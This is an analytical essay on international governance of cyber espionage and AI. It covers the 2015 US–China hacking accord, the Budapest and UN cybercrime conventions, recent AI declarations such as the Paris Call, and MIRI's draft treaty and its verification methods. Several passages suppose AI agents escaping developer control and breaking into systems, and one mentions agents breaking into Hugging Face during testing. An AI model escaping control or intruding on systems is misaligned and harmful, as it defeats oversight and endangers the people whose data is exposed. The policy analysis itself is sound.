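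Obama and Xi announced their accord at the White House on 25 September 2015. In *The President's News Conference With President Xi Jinping of China* (American Presidency Project, 2015), Obama says that neither government will "conduct or knowingly support" the theft of intellectual property by hacking for commercial advantage. He adds that the United States did not do this anyway, so by its own account it gave up nothing. China had always denied doing it, so both governments could make the promise without admitting to anything. Xi also avoided a quarrel over sanctions during his state visit.

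The promise had two large gaps. It left governments free to spy for military or political reasons, and the same stolen file can have both military and commercial uses. In 2014, for example, American prosecutors had charged a Chinese businessman over stolen data on Boeing and Lockheed Martin military aircraft, which would interest both an air force and a rival manufacturer. Because of the word "knowingly", a government could also blame contractors and claim not to have known what they were doing.

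The United States and China each promised to reply promptly when the other asked for help with a hacking case. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi's September 2015 State Visit* explains that officials would meet twice a year to review those replies. There were no inspectors, so verification otherwise depended on victims and intelligence agencies noticing a theft and working out who was behind it. Obama said the question now was "are words followed by actions?" and kept open the option of sanctions.

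### What happened to the intrusions

FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It recorded more than 70 break-ins by these groups in April 2014 and fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Thirteen groups still broke into American, European and Japanese companies between September 2015 and June 2016.

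The fall in Chinese hacking began in mid-2014, more than a year before the accord. NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US* reports that it was steepest in the summer of 2015, just before the two leaders met. FireEye could count only the intrusions it saw, mainly through its customers and investigations. Its director of threat intelligence told Fortune's *Data Sheet* (2016) that it was difficult to know whether the remaining intruders worked for the state and whether their motives were commercial. The figures therefore measure Chinese hacking in general, although the accord covered only one kind.

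Later American charges suggest that commercial theft continued. In November 2017 prosecutors charged three employees of a Chinese security firm, partly over files stolen from the navigation company Trimble in January 2016, less than four months after the accord. The prosecutors did not accuse the Chinese government of involvement. In December 2018 they charged two men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to break into companies that manage other firms' computer systems, and through them into the systems of clients in at least a dozen countries. American officials said this violated the 2015 accord, which China denied. The accused never stood trial, so no court has tested the evidence.

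There are three main explanations for the drop.

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| The accord and the threat of sanctions | The steepest fall came as sanctions loomed | The decline began over a year before the accord |
| China's military reform | Xi was centralising cyber operations and punishing officials who used state resources for themselves | The main reorganisation of the army's cyber forces came only in December 2015 |
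| Better concealment | Later charges describe break-ins through trusted suppliers, which are harder to notice | The fall was very large |

Concealment is unlikely to explain the whole drop. Suppose FireEye detected half of all break-ins in April 2014, when it recorded 70, so the true number was 140. If the true number stayed at 140, FireEye was detecting less than 4 percent of break-ins two years later. Its detection rate would have had to fall that far while it was looking for exactly these groups. The figures are easier to believe if real break-ins fell by half and the remaining hackers hid better.

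Military reform and American pressure probably both mattered, and they are hard to separate. FireEye credited both, along with public exposure of Chinese hacking, and American intelligence officials largely agreed (Sanger, 2016, *Chinese Curb Cyberattacks on U.S. Interests, Report Finds*). The United States charged army officers in 2014 and associates of a civilian ministry in 2018, which would fit a transfer of hacking from the army to the ministry. The timing suggests that the threat of punishment had more effect than Beijing's promise. That threat was weaker by 2018, when the United States imposed tariffs on Chinese goods partly because of technology theft, leaving Beijing less to lose by breaking its word.

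### Two conventions on cybercrime

Police investigating a fraud often need data from a server in another country, where they have no authority. Traditionally, the two governments need a legal assistance treaty, and a country that wanted one with every other UN member would have to negotiate 192 of them. Many developing countries have only a few. A convention on cybercrime replaces these separate treaties with one set of rules and requires its members to criminalize the same acts, so a person suspected of a crime in one member country can also be a suspect in another.

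The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, drew up the Budapest Convention with the United States, Canada, Japan and South Africa. Other countries can join only by invitation. The existing members examine an applicant's laws and safeguards and must agree unanimously, according to *From Budapest to Hanoi* (Propp and Kennedy-Mayo, 2025). The UN convention is open to every UN member. The table compares the two conventions.

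| | Budapest Convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Shared crimes | Nine, including hacking, interception, computer fraud and copyright infringement | Eleven, mostly the same, with grooming of children, sharing intimate images and money laundering added and copyright left out |
| Help with evidence | For any crime that leaves electronic evidence | For the eleven crimes and any other with a maximum sentence of at least four years |
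| Extradition | For the shared crimes, if both countries punish the act | The same in outline, with more detail |
| Human rights standard | Names particular human rights treaties | Refers to "international human rights law" in general |
| Refusing a request for evidence | Allowed for political offences | No general exception for political offences, but allowed if the request aims to punish someone for political opinions, religion, ethnicity or similar reasons |
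| Membership | 82 parties in June 2026 | 96 signatures and 3 ratifications in December 2026 |

The first count comes from the Council of Europe's *State of signatures, ratifications and accessions to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026), and the second from Propp's *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse* (2026). The UN convention needs 40 ratifications to enter into force. Australia, Britain, Canada and two-thirds of EU member states have signed it, but the United States has not. Vietnam, which hosted the signing ceremony in Hanoi in October 2025, was among the first three countries to ratify it.

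The *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* (Council of the European Union, 2025) sets out how one state can request electronic evidence from another. Suppose that Vietnamese police trace a fraud to an account on an Australian server, and that both countries have ratified the convention. Vietnam's contact point can reach Australia's at any hour and ask it to have the data preserved for at least 60 days. Australia normally cannot refuse on the ground that the act is legal there, because preserving the data does not hand it over. Vietnam then sends a written request for the data in a language Australia has told the UN it accepts. Australian officials carry out the request under Australian law, and Vietnam may use the evidence only for the stated purpose unless Australia agrees otherwise or the evidence clears the accused.

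Australia could refuse the second step, for instance if the act is not a crime in both countries or if helping would harm its security or "other essential interests", but it would have to give reasons. These exceptions make joining less risky, but they also let a government join and then help very little.

Extradition works similarly. A country may refuse to hand over its own citizens, as Russia and China do, but if nationality is its only reason, it must submit the case to its own prosecutors. The country that requested extradition cannot make those prosecutors pursue it vigorously.

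Most governments were mainly interested in the convention as a way to collect and share evidence. Walker and Oliveira (2024) write in *The final call* that this interest drove the negotiations. The convention also encourages members to train each other's investigators, including in languages and in how to write a request that a foreign authority will accept. Countries with few specialists could benefit a good deal from this training, but wealthier members are only required to "consider" providing it.

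A government that asks another member for evidence knows whether it received an answer, and it can refuse requests from members that never help. That makes cooperation on evidence closer to self-enforcing than a promise not to hack, but politics can still stop it. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil after an American request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation soon ended.

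### "Information security" and "cybersecurity"

In American and European usage, cybersecurity means protecting computers, networks and data from intrusion or damage. Russia and China prefer "information security", which also covers the effect of information on people and on political stability. An opinion article in The Hill describes the Russian term as both psychological and technical. A 2009 agreement of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members include both countries, lists among its main threats the spread of information harmful to other states' political systems and moral or cultural life. A virus that shuts down a power station is a threat under either definition, but a foreign news site that criticises the government is a threat only under the Russian and Chinese one.

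Moscow and Beijing wanted a UN text partly because they could help write it from the start, and no committee of existing members would examine their laws before they joined. Sovereignty was another reason. The Budapest Convention lets investigators obtain data stored in another member country with the consent of someone entitled to disclose it, without asking that country's government. Russia regarded this as an intrusion and never signed, although a former Council of Europe official thinks Russia misread the provision, according to Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against 'extremism,' 'subversion'*.

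Russia circulated a draft convention on "information crime" in 2017. Two years later, with China among its co-sponsors, it won a vote to begin negotiations by 79 to 60, against American and European opposition. Its later proposals would have criminalized "extremism" and "incitement to subversive activity". Many countries found these vague and alarming, and the Algerian chair of the talks left them out. In the final session Iran, with Russian support, forced a series of votes on removing human rights safeguards, but only about twenty countries voted with it each time. The General Assembly adopted the convention by consensus in December 2024.

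Negotiators also argued about the title. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* reports that Russia objected to "cybercrime" and wanted "information and communications technologies". The final version uses "cybercrime" in the title and the longer phrase in the subtitle. The convention leaves "cybercrime" undefined and describes each crime in terms of an "information and communications technology system", which it defines as any device or group of connected devices that processes electronic data automatically under a program. Governments with very different ideas of security could accept this definition because it covers machines and not what people read on them.

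### What rights groups and companies feared

Critics accepted that police need electronic evidence, but objected to how widely governments could use the new powers. If a country punishes insults to its president with five years in prison, the insult counts as a "serious crime" under the convention, and the country could ask another member for an exiled journalist's emails. A democracy could refuse because the insult is not a crime there and the request is political. But an authoritarian government could hand over the emails, and both governments could cite a UN treaty as justification. The convention forbids interpretations that permit the suppression of free expression, but the governments involved would interpret it themselves. Members can take disputes to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but Vietnam has already opted out of this procedure, according to the Dutch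 Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime*.

The agreement requires members to be able to order anyone who understands a computer system to help the police search it. Companies worried about what this would mean for their staff, and Microsoft warned that a government could use the power to make a visiting engineer reveal secrets about critical infrastructure. Security researchers, who break into systems to find flaws, wanted an explicit exemption but received only a sentence recognising their contributions.

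Some of the criticism of the UN convention applies equally to the Budapest Convention, which gives police almost the same powers at home and allows requests about even more crimes. The Council of Europe's own analysts judged the UN text largely consistent with Budapest. If two members already have a treaty covering such requests, its rules apply unless they agree otherwise. Some American critics therefore seem to overstate their objection that the UN convention leaves less room to refuse a Chinese request than the existing treaty between the two countries. Membership is the more serious difference, because similar powers are riskier in a treaty that any government can join than in one whose members examine each applicant first.

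The argument about content continues. In return for leaving out the Russian proposals, negotiators agreed to discuss a supplementary protocol, and they are due to meet in January 2027. *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* (Anjum and Abdalla, 2026) describes the drafts. China would make it a crime to spread false information intentionally with AI, and would allow action against technical and payment services that should have known about a customer's crimes. Russia proposes a longer list of crimes, including extremism, offences about historical content and the criminal use of AI. Britain wants proof that neither the convention nor any other treaty already covers a proposed crime. Without consensus, Russia and its allies would need a two-thirds majority, which they will struggle to find, and a protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join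 it.

### Applying this to AI

Negotiators on AI security could borrow the rule on preserving evidence almost unchanged. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, the two governments would probably disagree at first about whether it was an accident, a crime or an attack. They could still agree beforehand to have their companies keep the agent's records for 60 days whenever the other government asked. The planned US–China incident channel has no such rule. Keeping the records takes little effort and reveals nothing until the government holding them decides to share them.

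The cybercrime conventions would be of limited use if an AI agent escaped its developer's control and broke into a computer system. They cover only intentional hacking, and the developer may not have intended the break-in. An AI agreement would need a duty that applied to the intrusion itself, whether or not police suspected anyone of a crime.

A promise not to steal AI models would mean little unless thefts could be attributed to the government that made it. American agencies think Beijing probably knew of Chinese companies' distillation campaigns, but awareness is not necessarily the knowing support that the 2015 accord ruled out. Negotiators could close this gap by making each government responsible for stopping theft carried out from its territory once the other had presented evidence. The accuser would then have to reveal something about how it had traced the thieves, which intelligence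 agencies dislike doing.

The 2015 distinction between commercial and military spying would not work for frontier AI either. The weights of a leading model are valuable to both companies and armies, so a government caught stealing them could always claim a security purpose. A ban on stealing them for any reason would be clearer, but it would require both governments to give up one of the intelligence targets they most want, and each would suspect the other of cheating.

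The Chinese and Russian drafts show how easily a security agreement could become one about speech. Under a treaty against "harmful uses of AI", every government could try to add whatever it considered harmful. A short list of technical acts, such as breaking into computers or stealing model weights, would be harder to abuse, and it could use neutral definitions like the UN convention's definition of a computer system. China might accept such a list more readily if it could raise disinformation elsewhere. But postponing that dispute to a later protocol would leave companies and rights groups unsure, as they are now, what the agreement might eventually cover.

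## Conventions, declarations and coalitions on AI

Most governments have no part in the US–China talks on AI, but they can join many other agreements. Some concern AI's risks, and others promise access to chips, models or training. None of the agreements in the table penalises members for breaking their promises.

| Agreement | Who has joined | What members promise | How others can check | What members gain |
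|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention on AI (2024) | 20 states and the EU have signed; only the EU has ratified | AI that respects human rights, democracy and the rule of law | Reports to a conference of members, once the treaty is in force | A part in that conference |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models (September 2026) | 20 states and the European Commission at its launch | Nothing specific | No procedure | Influence over plans for an international institution |
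| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security (November 2026) | Nine states and at least nine companies | Common test methods, shutdown mechanisms, incident warnings | Published test results | Other members' methods and warnings |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance (July 2026) | Open to all 193 UN members | Nothing | No procedure | A voice |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation (July 2026) | 38 signatories after a month | No clear commitments | No public procedure | Chinese help in building up AI |
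| Pax Silica (December 2025) | 24 signatories | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains | No public procedure | Closer ties to American suppliers |

### A treaty that is not yet in force

The Council of Europe opened the first legally binding international treaty on AI for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council's 46 members negotiated the text with the EU and 11 non-member states, including the United States and Japan. Governments that join must make sure AI systems respect human rights and do not undermine democratic institutions such as independent courts.

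The treaty accommodates different legal systems by setting aims and letting each government choose how to meet them. Under Article 3 (reproduced on the Swedish legal site lagen.nu), a government must apply the treaty to its own public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, it only has to "address risks and impacts" in keeping with the treaty's purpose, and declare how it will do so. SecurityWeek points out that this leaves private industry less restrained than public bodies.

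The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces declarations by Norway, Ukraine and the EU on how they will carry out the treaty. Norway will apply the treaty's principles directly to companies. Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures" but does not specify them. The EU will rely mainly on its 2024 AI Act. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the EU postponed the Act's obligations for high-risk AI systems by 16 months soon after ratifying the treaty. The treaty did not prevent this because it was not in force and leaves such details to its members.

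This flexibility makes the treaty less useful for AI security, because companies build most frontier AI. The exemptions limit it further. Governments need not apply the treaty when they use AI to protect national security, although they must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The treaty does not cover national defence, and it covers research and development only if testing an AI system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

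Suppose an AI agent escapes during a company's test and copies patients' medical records. The research exemption would probably not apply, because the test interfered with the patients' privacy. But the company's government might have promised only to take "appropriate measures" for private companies, and could argue that its existing laws were enough. If an intelligence agency had sent the agent to copy the same records, its government could claim the national security exemption.

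When the treaty opened for signature, the Council of Europe's secretary general hoped that ratifications would follow "quickly", Irish Tech News reported. By June 2026 it had 21 signatories, including Britain, Canada and the United States, but only the EU had ratified it (Council of Europe, 2026). To enter into force, the treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, according to Wahl's *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state. The Dutch Treaty Database lists no other ratifications, so the treaty does not yet bind anyone.

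China took no part in the negotiations. It could join only after the treaty took effect, and only if every existing party agreed to invite it. It would also have to accept a text that protects the separation of powers, so the treaty is much better at reconciling the laws of different democracies than at reconciling different political systems. Although the text is in just two European languages, the official version from the Council of Europe (2024) includes a correction to the French, which the members' representatives approved almost eight months after the first governments had signed.

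### Two calls in two months

On 21 September 2026 the leaders of Finland and Norway launched an appeal about the most capable AI models. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists leaders from 20 states, including Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, as well as the president of the European Commission. Neither the United States nor China signed at the launch.

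The leaders called on companies to adopt safety protocols with mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access. They wanted governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when models crossed agreed levels of capability. But signing did not commit a government to pass a testing law, so it could sign while giving up almost nothing.

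President Macron hosted the Paris Call on 9 November. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists the first signatories as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omitted Sakana AI, one of the ten companies. Neither list included China, the United States, Google or Meta. However, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent joined the discussion.

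The most concrete promise came from the companies, which agreed to maintain mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. That would cover cases like the break-in at Hugging Face, which agents carried out while OpenAI was still testing them. The signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format and to create a public repository of test methods and results. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

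Other passages allow almost any conduct. Developers will support independent testing "where appropriate" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements". The signatories commit to comply strictly with the safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, but this does not bind a company whose government has no such standards. On incidents, they see value only in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The Paris Call has no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth.

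The September call demanded "mandatory" testing before release, while the Paris Call in November only supported outside testing where appropriate. The wording is probably weaker because AI companies signed the Paris Call, whereas the September call only made demands of them. Their signatures still have some value, because OpenAI and Anthropic have now made public promises to foreign governments, even though their own government has not.

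The shutdown promise has a gap, because a company cannot switch off copies of a model that other people have downloaded. The Paris Call acknowledges that users can remove the safeguards from these copies and says developers should address this risk while preserving the benefits of open models, but it does not restrict the release of open models.

The published texts also differ by one word, "verification". Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch version include it among the matters that need urgent results, while the Canadian version omits it. This hardly matters in a declaration without legal force, but in a treaty it could affect whether members had to accept inspections.

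France found many more partners for a separate declaration on protecting children from AI. Dozens of countries signed it, according to The National's *UAE joins French AI safety declaration to protect children* (2026). Few governments would see that goal as a threat to their position in the AI race.

### The United Nations track

The UN has set up a panel of 40 scientists to review the evidence on AI, and a Global Dialogue in which governments discuss it. According to the panel's first report, which it presented in Geneva in July 2026, the United States has about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has about 15 percent. An agreement between those two countries alone could therefore cover about 90 percent of this computing power.

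According to Tanner and colleagues, the panel also reported that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle is doubling every four to seven months, while reliable ways to control them lag behind. It warned that clear evidence of a danger may come too late for governments to act on it. But the panel's leaders chose not to make policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise its evidence. Rival governments will probably find it easier to accept the findings as a result, but also easier to ignore them.

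The Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, with companies, researchers and campaigners as well as governments. It had received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing power and institutions) first. Most other groups ranked safety first.

These priorities can be compatible. A government without computers or experts cannot test a model that its hospitals use, and has to accept what the developer or a foreign institute tells it. The panel similarly found that the divide between countries comes from unequal influence over how AI develops as well as unequal access to it. But a country could also use new skills and computing power to build AI faster, so capacity-building improves security only if some of it goes towards testing and oversight.

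On 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres gave countries a year to develop a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session of the Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, six months before the deadline.

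American opposition is a bigger obstacle. Four days before Guterres spoke, Trump told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* cites a September post in which Trump wrote "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and presented his own leadership and regulatory powers as sufficient protection. Trump has nevertheless accepted an incident channel with China. The administration seems to prefer deals that it negotiates itself and can leave easily, and a UN body with independent oversight would not meet either condition.

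Tanner and colleagues summarised a private discussion in which experts doubted that the General Assembly could achieve much unless Washington and Beijing first cooperated on specific problems, such as incidents involving open models. One expert said the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like an orchestra's conductor, instead of creating new rules.

### Chinese and American offers

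China presents itself as the partner of countries that feel excluded from decisions about AI. Its premier proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation in 2025, and 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai in July 2026. Asia Times (2026) reports that China has AI partnerships with 28 nations, mostly in the Global South, which may be the 29 signatories minus China. It also quotes the Chinese columnist Chen Xia, who accuses Washington of seeking rules that would lock other nations into permanent disadvantage and says China wants a fairer voice in governing AI.

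Chinese officials promised to help members develop their own AI and released an action plan covering eight areas, including computing, open models and security. Experts at the discussion noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and one called it an "optics exercise" without clear commitments. They thought China had helped other countries more by releasing free models than through diplomacy.

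A country has no reason to join the organisation to get free models, since it can download them anyway. This may change, because the experts also saw Chinese developers moving towards staged releases under commercial pressure. If the best models were no longer free, Beijing could reserve early access to them for its partners.

The United States offers partners a place in its supply chain. An executive order of July 2025 set up a programme to export complete packages of American AI, from chips and data centres to models and applications. In December the State Department launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure supplies of chips, AI and rare earths. Ten more partners, including the EU, Germany, Argentina and Kazakhstan, joined at a summit in June 2026. At the summit, the United States and 34 other countries also endorsed a joint statement in favour of AI-led growth.

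The material benefits of Pax Silica have so far been small. The State Department plans to fund three projects, each worth between $1 million and $50 million, and will start by helping Panama's ports track and speed up shipments of chips and minerals. Several experts asked what the coalition had to offer, since it had no public framework or plan. Many members still wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models, because the US government had held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5.

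### Rewards for safety or for loyalty

Neither Washington's offer of chips nor Beijing's offer of help clearly rewards a country for making AI safer. No published rule gives a government more of either for requiring independent testing and reporting incidents.

American chip sales come closest to an exception. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy advanced chips if they met strict security and reporting requirements. Such conditions can protect chips and models from theft, which is part of AI security. They do not require the buyer to test models for dangerous abilities or prevent loss of control. Washington also has its own reason to impose them, since it wants to keep China from getting the chips.

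A Chinese government research academy launched an initiative in Geneva to pool methods and resources for testing models. This could help countries that lack their own institutes, but participation is voluntary, and the academy did not make other Chinese help conditional on it.

Competition between the suppliers makes safety conditions hard to add. Suppose that a country can accept only one offer, and values the American one at 5 and the Chinese one at 4. If the United States added safety rules that lowered the value of its offer by 2, the offer would be worth only 3, and the country would choose China's. The United States could therefore add only rules that lowered the value by 1 or less. But if China imposed the same rules, the offers would be worth 3 and 2, and the country would still choose the American one. With these numbers, neither supplier would lose a customer by adopting a common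 minimum standard. The main nuclear exporters solved a similar problem in 1992, when they all began to require full inspections.

In practice, many countries avoid choosing sides. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica in June and signed the Finnish–Norwegian call in September. In several countries, some companies are turning to Chinese models where American ones are less accessible or affordable, while others combine the two. This gives smaller countries some bargaining power, which they could use to ask both American and Chinese suppliers for safer products. At the Geneva Dialogue, though, their governments put capacity first.

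### The case for broad, weak texts, and the case against

Governments can defend agreements with few duties on three grounds. The simplest is legitimacy, because countries that helped write a rule have more reason to apply it than countries that received it from Washington or Beijing. The September call included a request that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted testing, which may help explain why Kenya and South Africa signed it.

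Weak agreements can also create useful habits. The G7's Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary scheme under which companies report how they manage risks, now encourages them to use a common classification of AI incidents. California and New York have also coordinated their definitions of an incident. If governments got used to classifying incidents the same way, a later treaty could make reporting compulsory without a new argument over definitions. The US–China channel could use the same categories.

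The hope that AI agreements will be tightened later rests partly on the example of ozone, where a convention that set no limits led to the Montreal Protocol. But new evidence and the prospect of profits from substitutes helped bring about that protocol, and the AI texts have not become steadily stricter so far. The Paris Call refers to the September call and several earlier efforts, yet its wording on testing is weaker. In June 2026 the G7 leaders' declarations did not mention the Hiroshima scheme, although their governments had updated it the month before.

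The main objection is that governments can join such agreements without changing anything. As with the NPT, a long list of members may partly reflect which states were already willing to comply. The EU, for example, ratified the Council of Europe treaty but intends to comply mainly through a law it had already passed. Governments can also offer worried voters a declaration instead of a law. In *Statement*, a response from the campaign group the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed world leaders' calls at the UN in September but argued that the urgency of the situation required practical solutions.

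Some weak promises are better than others because outsiders can check whether members keep them. Outsiders will be able to see whether the Paris Call's public repository exists and whether its test results are comparable. But they can't show that a government has failed to explore a cooperation mechanism if the text sets no deadline.

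## Draft treaties to limit frontier AI

Governments that signed the Paris Call can still develop AI largely as they like. Several researchers have drafted treaties that would take this freedom away. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. They think superintelligence built with anything like today's methods could kill everyone, and they want to postpone it, for decades if necessary.

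No government has taken up the draft, and Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it is missing. Its fifteen articles are still useful because they specify what the United States and China would have to give up and how far each could hold the other to its commitments.

### A council of two

The United States and China would start as the only members of an Executive Council, which would decide by consensus and could later admit others. A technical body would coordinate inspections and adjust the rules, but either council member could veto its decisions. In an emergency, the head of that body could lower a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

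The draft's central rule would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who would check that the developer used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. A separate limit of 10²³ operations would stop developers from heavily retraining existing models. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025. Developers had released many of them for download, and people could keep using these.

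The ban would restrict developers immediately, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the permitted amount of computation. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous. They point out that the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 also set limits below what states already had, and required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships.

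Inspectors would need to know where the chips are to enforce the training limit, so governments would have 120 days to put every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips in a declared facility. Owners would keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they were. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Someone with an undeclared cluster of that size could easily evade the approval rule, because reaching its threshold of 10²² operations would take about a week. Reaching the ban's threshold of 10²⁴ would take about two years. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

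The draft treaty's most unusual articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, one chip could do the work of 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to worry about ordinary computers. The draft would therefore ban or supervise work on more efficient training, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. Nobody could fund, publish or teach the banned research. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal.

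The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not test for this ability, so the draft presumes that anyone who exceeds the compute limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. American and Chinese lawyers could therefore establish a violation without agreeing on what a developer intended or how to translate "superintelligence".

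### Rewards and penalties for other states

Member states could own and run advanced chips under inspection, but could not sell chips or chipmaking equipment to non-members. In a later post, the MIRI Technical Governance Team proposes more rewards for joining, including use of the members' computing clusters for beneficial projects and technical help for poorer countries. It also suggests banning imports of AI services from non-members, much as the Montreal Protocol did for CFCs.

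The chip ban would be powerful if both the United States and China enforced it, because almost every company that can make advanced chips depends on one or the other. Chips already held by countries outside the treaty would also wear out. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, as it already does for its nuclear plants under an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

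If a state tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally start with sanctions. They could then sabotage the project by hacking, seize its chips and, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. A member that attacked would have to publish its reasons and stop once the threat had passed, and the other members promise in advance not to retaliate. Scher and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm with which the United States and Israel reportedly wrecked Iranian centrifuges, and the air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. In both cases the attackers were much stronger than their target. It is hard to believe that China or the United States would accept a strike by the other on one of its data centres, even if both had signed the treaty.

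The two founders would also be hard to inspect against their will. Under the draft, a government must open a suspicious site within 24 hours of a "challenge inspection" being called. But the council can call one only by consensus, so the United States and China could each block an inspection of their own territory. Each could also block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention, on which Scher and colleagues modelled this article, lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of its council votes to stop it.

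The draft partly fills this gap by letting both powers use their own intelligence services to check on each other. Even so, if one violated the treaty, the other could do little except expose the violation, threaten to resume development, or risk a war, so the treaty would have to be self-enforcing between the two states that matter most.

### Less restrictive plans

Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty, under which developers could train models above a compute threshold if they passed audits of the model, their information security and their management. An international network of AI institutes could pause development if it judged the risks unacceptable. If AI proved manageable, this treaty would sacrifice far fewer of its benefits than a ban would. But it would rely heavily on tests that cannot yet certify a model as safe, and on a network that so far has no Chinese member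 and no power to stop developers.

Experts also disagree widely on where to set a threshold. The thresholds in the proposals that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. Some proposals add a second threshold, above which only an international laboratory could train models.

The AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, has published a slower plan called "Plan A" (2026). According to *Agreements Have a Clock*, by the economist Li Gan, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They would pause AI development in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and resume it in 2040. During the pause, each side would declare its computing power, let inspectors count chips and audit data centres, and make its research transparent.

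Plan A would preserve more of AI's benefits than the MIRI draft, but its pause would begin with much more capable systems already in use. Scher and colleagues warn that once AI can do much of AI research, inspectors have to monitor what existing models are doing as well as look for new training. They hoped the MIRI draft could avoid this more invasive monitoring, since the models of mid-2025 did not seem capable enough to require it. AI now does a growing share of the leading companies' research, so even that draft would probably need it.

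### How inspectors could check

In a declared data centre, inspectors would need to confirm that the developer trained a model as reported, that the model meets the agreed rules, and that the reported work accounts for everything the chips did. They would also need to be confident that nobody had hidden another data centre. Baker and colleagues describe six ways to make these checks.

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
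|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | The chips keep a record of what they compute | A rival may not trust whoever made the chips |
| Taps on network connections | A device compares the data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Power meters and other sensors | Inspectors estimate how much work the chips did and repeat part of it on trusted computers | Researchers have not solved all the technical problems |
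| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent answers | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies, hacking and intercepted messages | Third countries cannot easily check the findings |

Governments could start using the last three methods with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. Scher and colleagues would therefore begin with on-site inspectors and switch off any chips whose use cannot be verified. They also suggest connecting chips with slow cables, over which developers using 2025 methods could still run finished models but could not train large ones.

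Interviews are fairly practical because the top AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them. The draft would protect whistleblowers from retaliation, cancel any contract that required their silence, and offer them asylum. Asylum is probably the most valuable of these, because an engineer who exposed a secret government project would be unlikely to get protection from that government.

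Inspection could also reveal the secrets a state most wants to keep. Baker and colleagues propose that both sides vet the monitoring devices and analyse the data on secured computers, without handing over the models. In *Part III* of a series on chips that can prove or enforce compliance, Aarne and Petrie (2025) address the related fear of a hidden back door. Each bloc could supply its own security processor for every chip, and the chip would lock if the two gave different results. A back door in one processor would then be useless without a matching one in the other.

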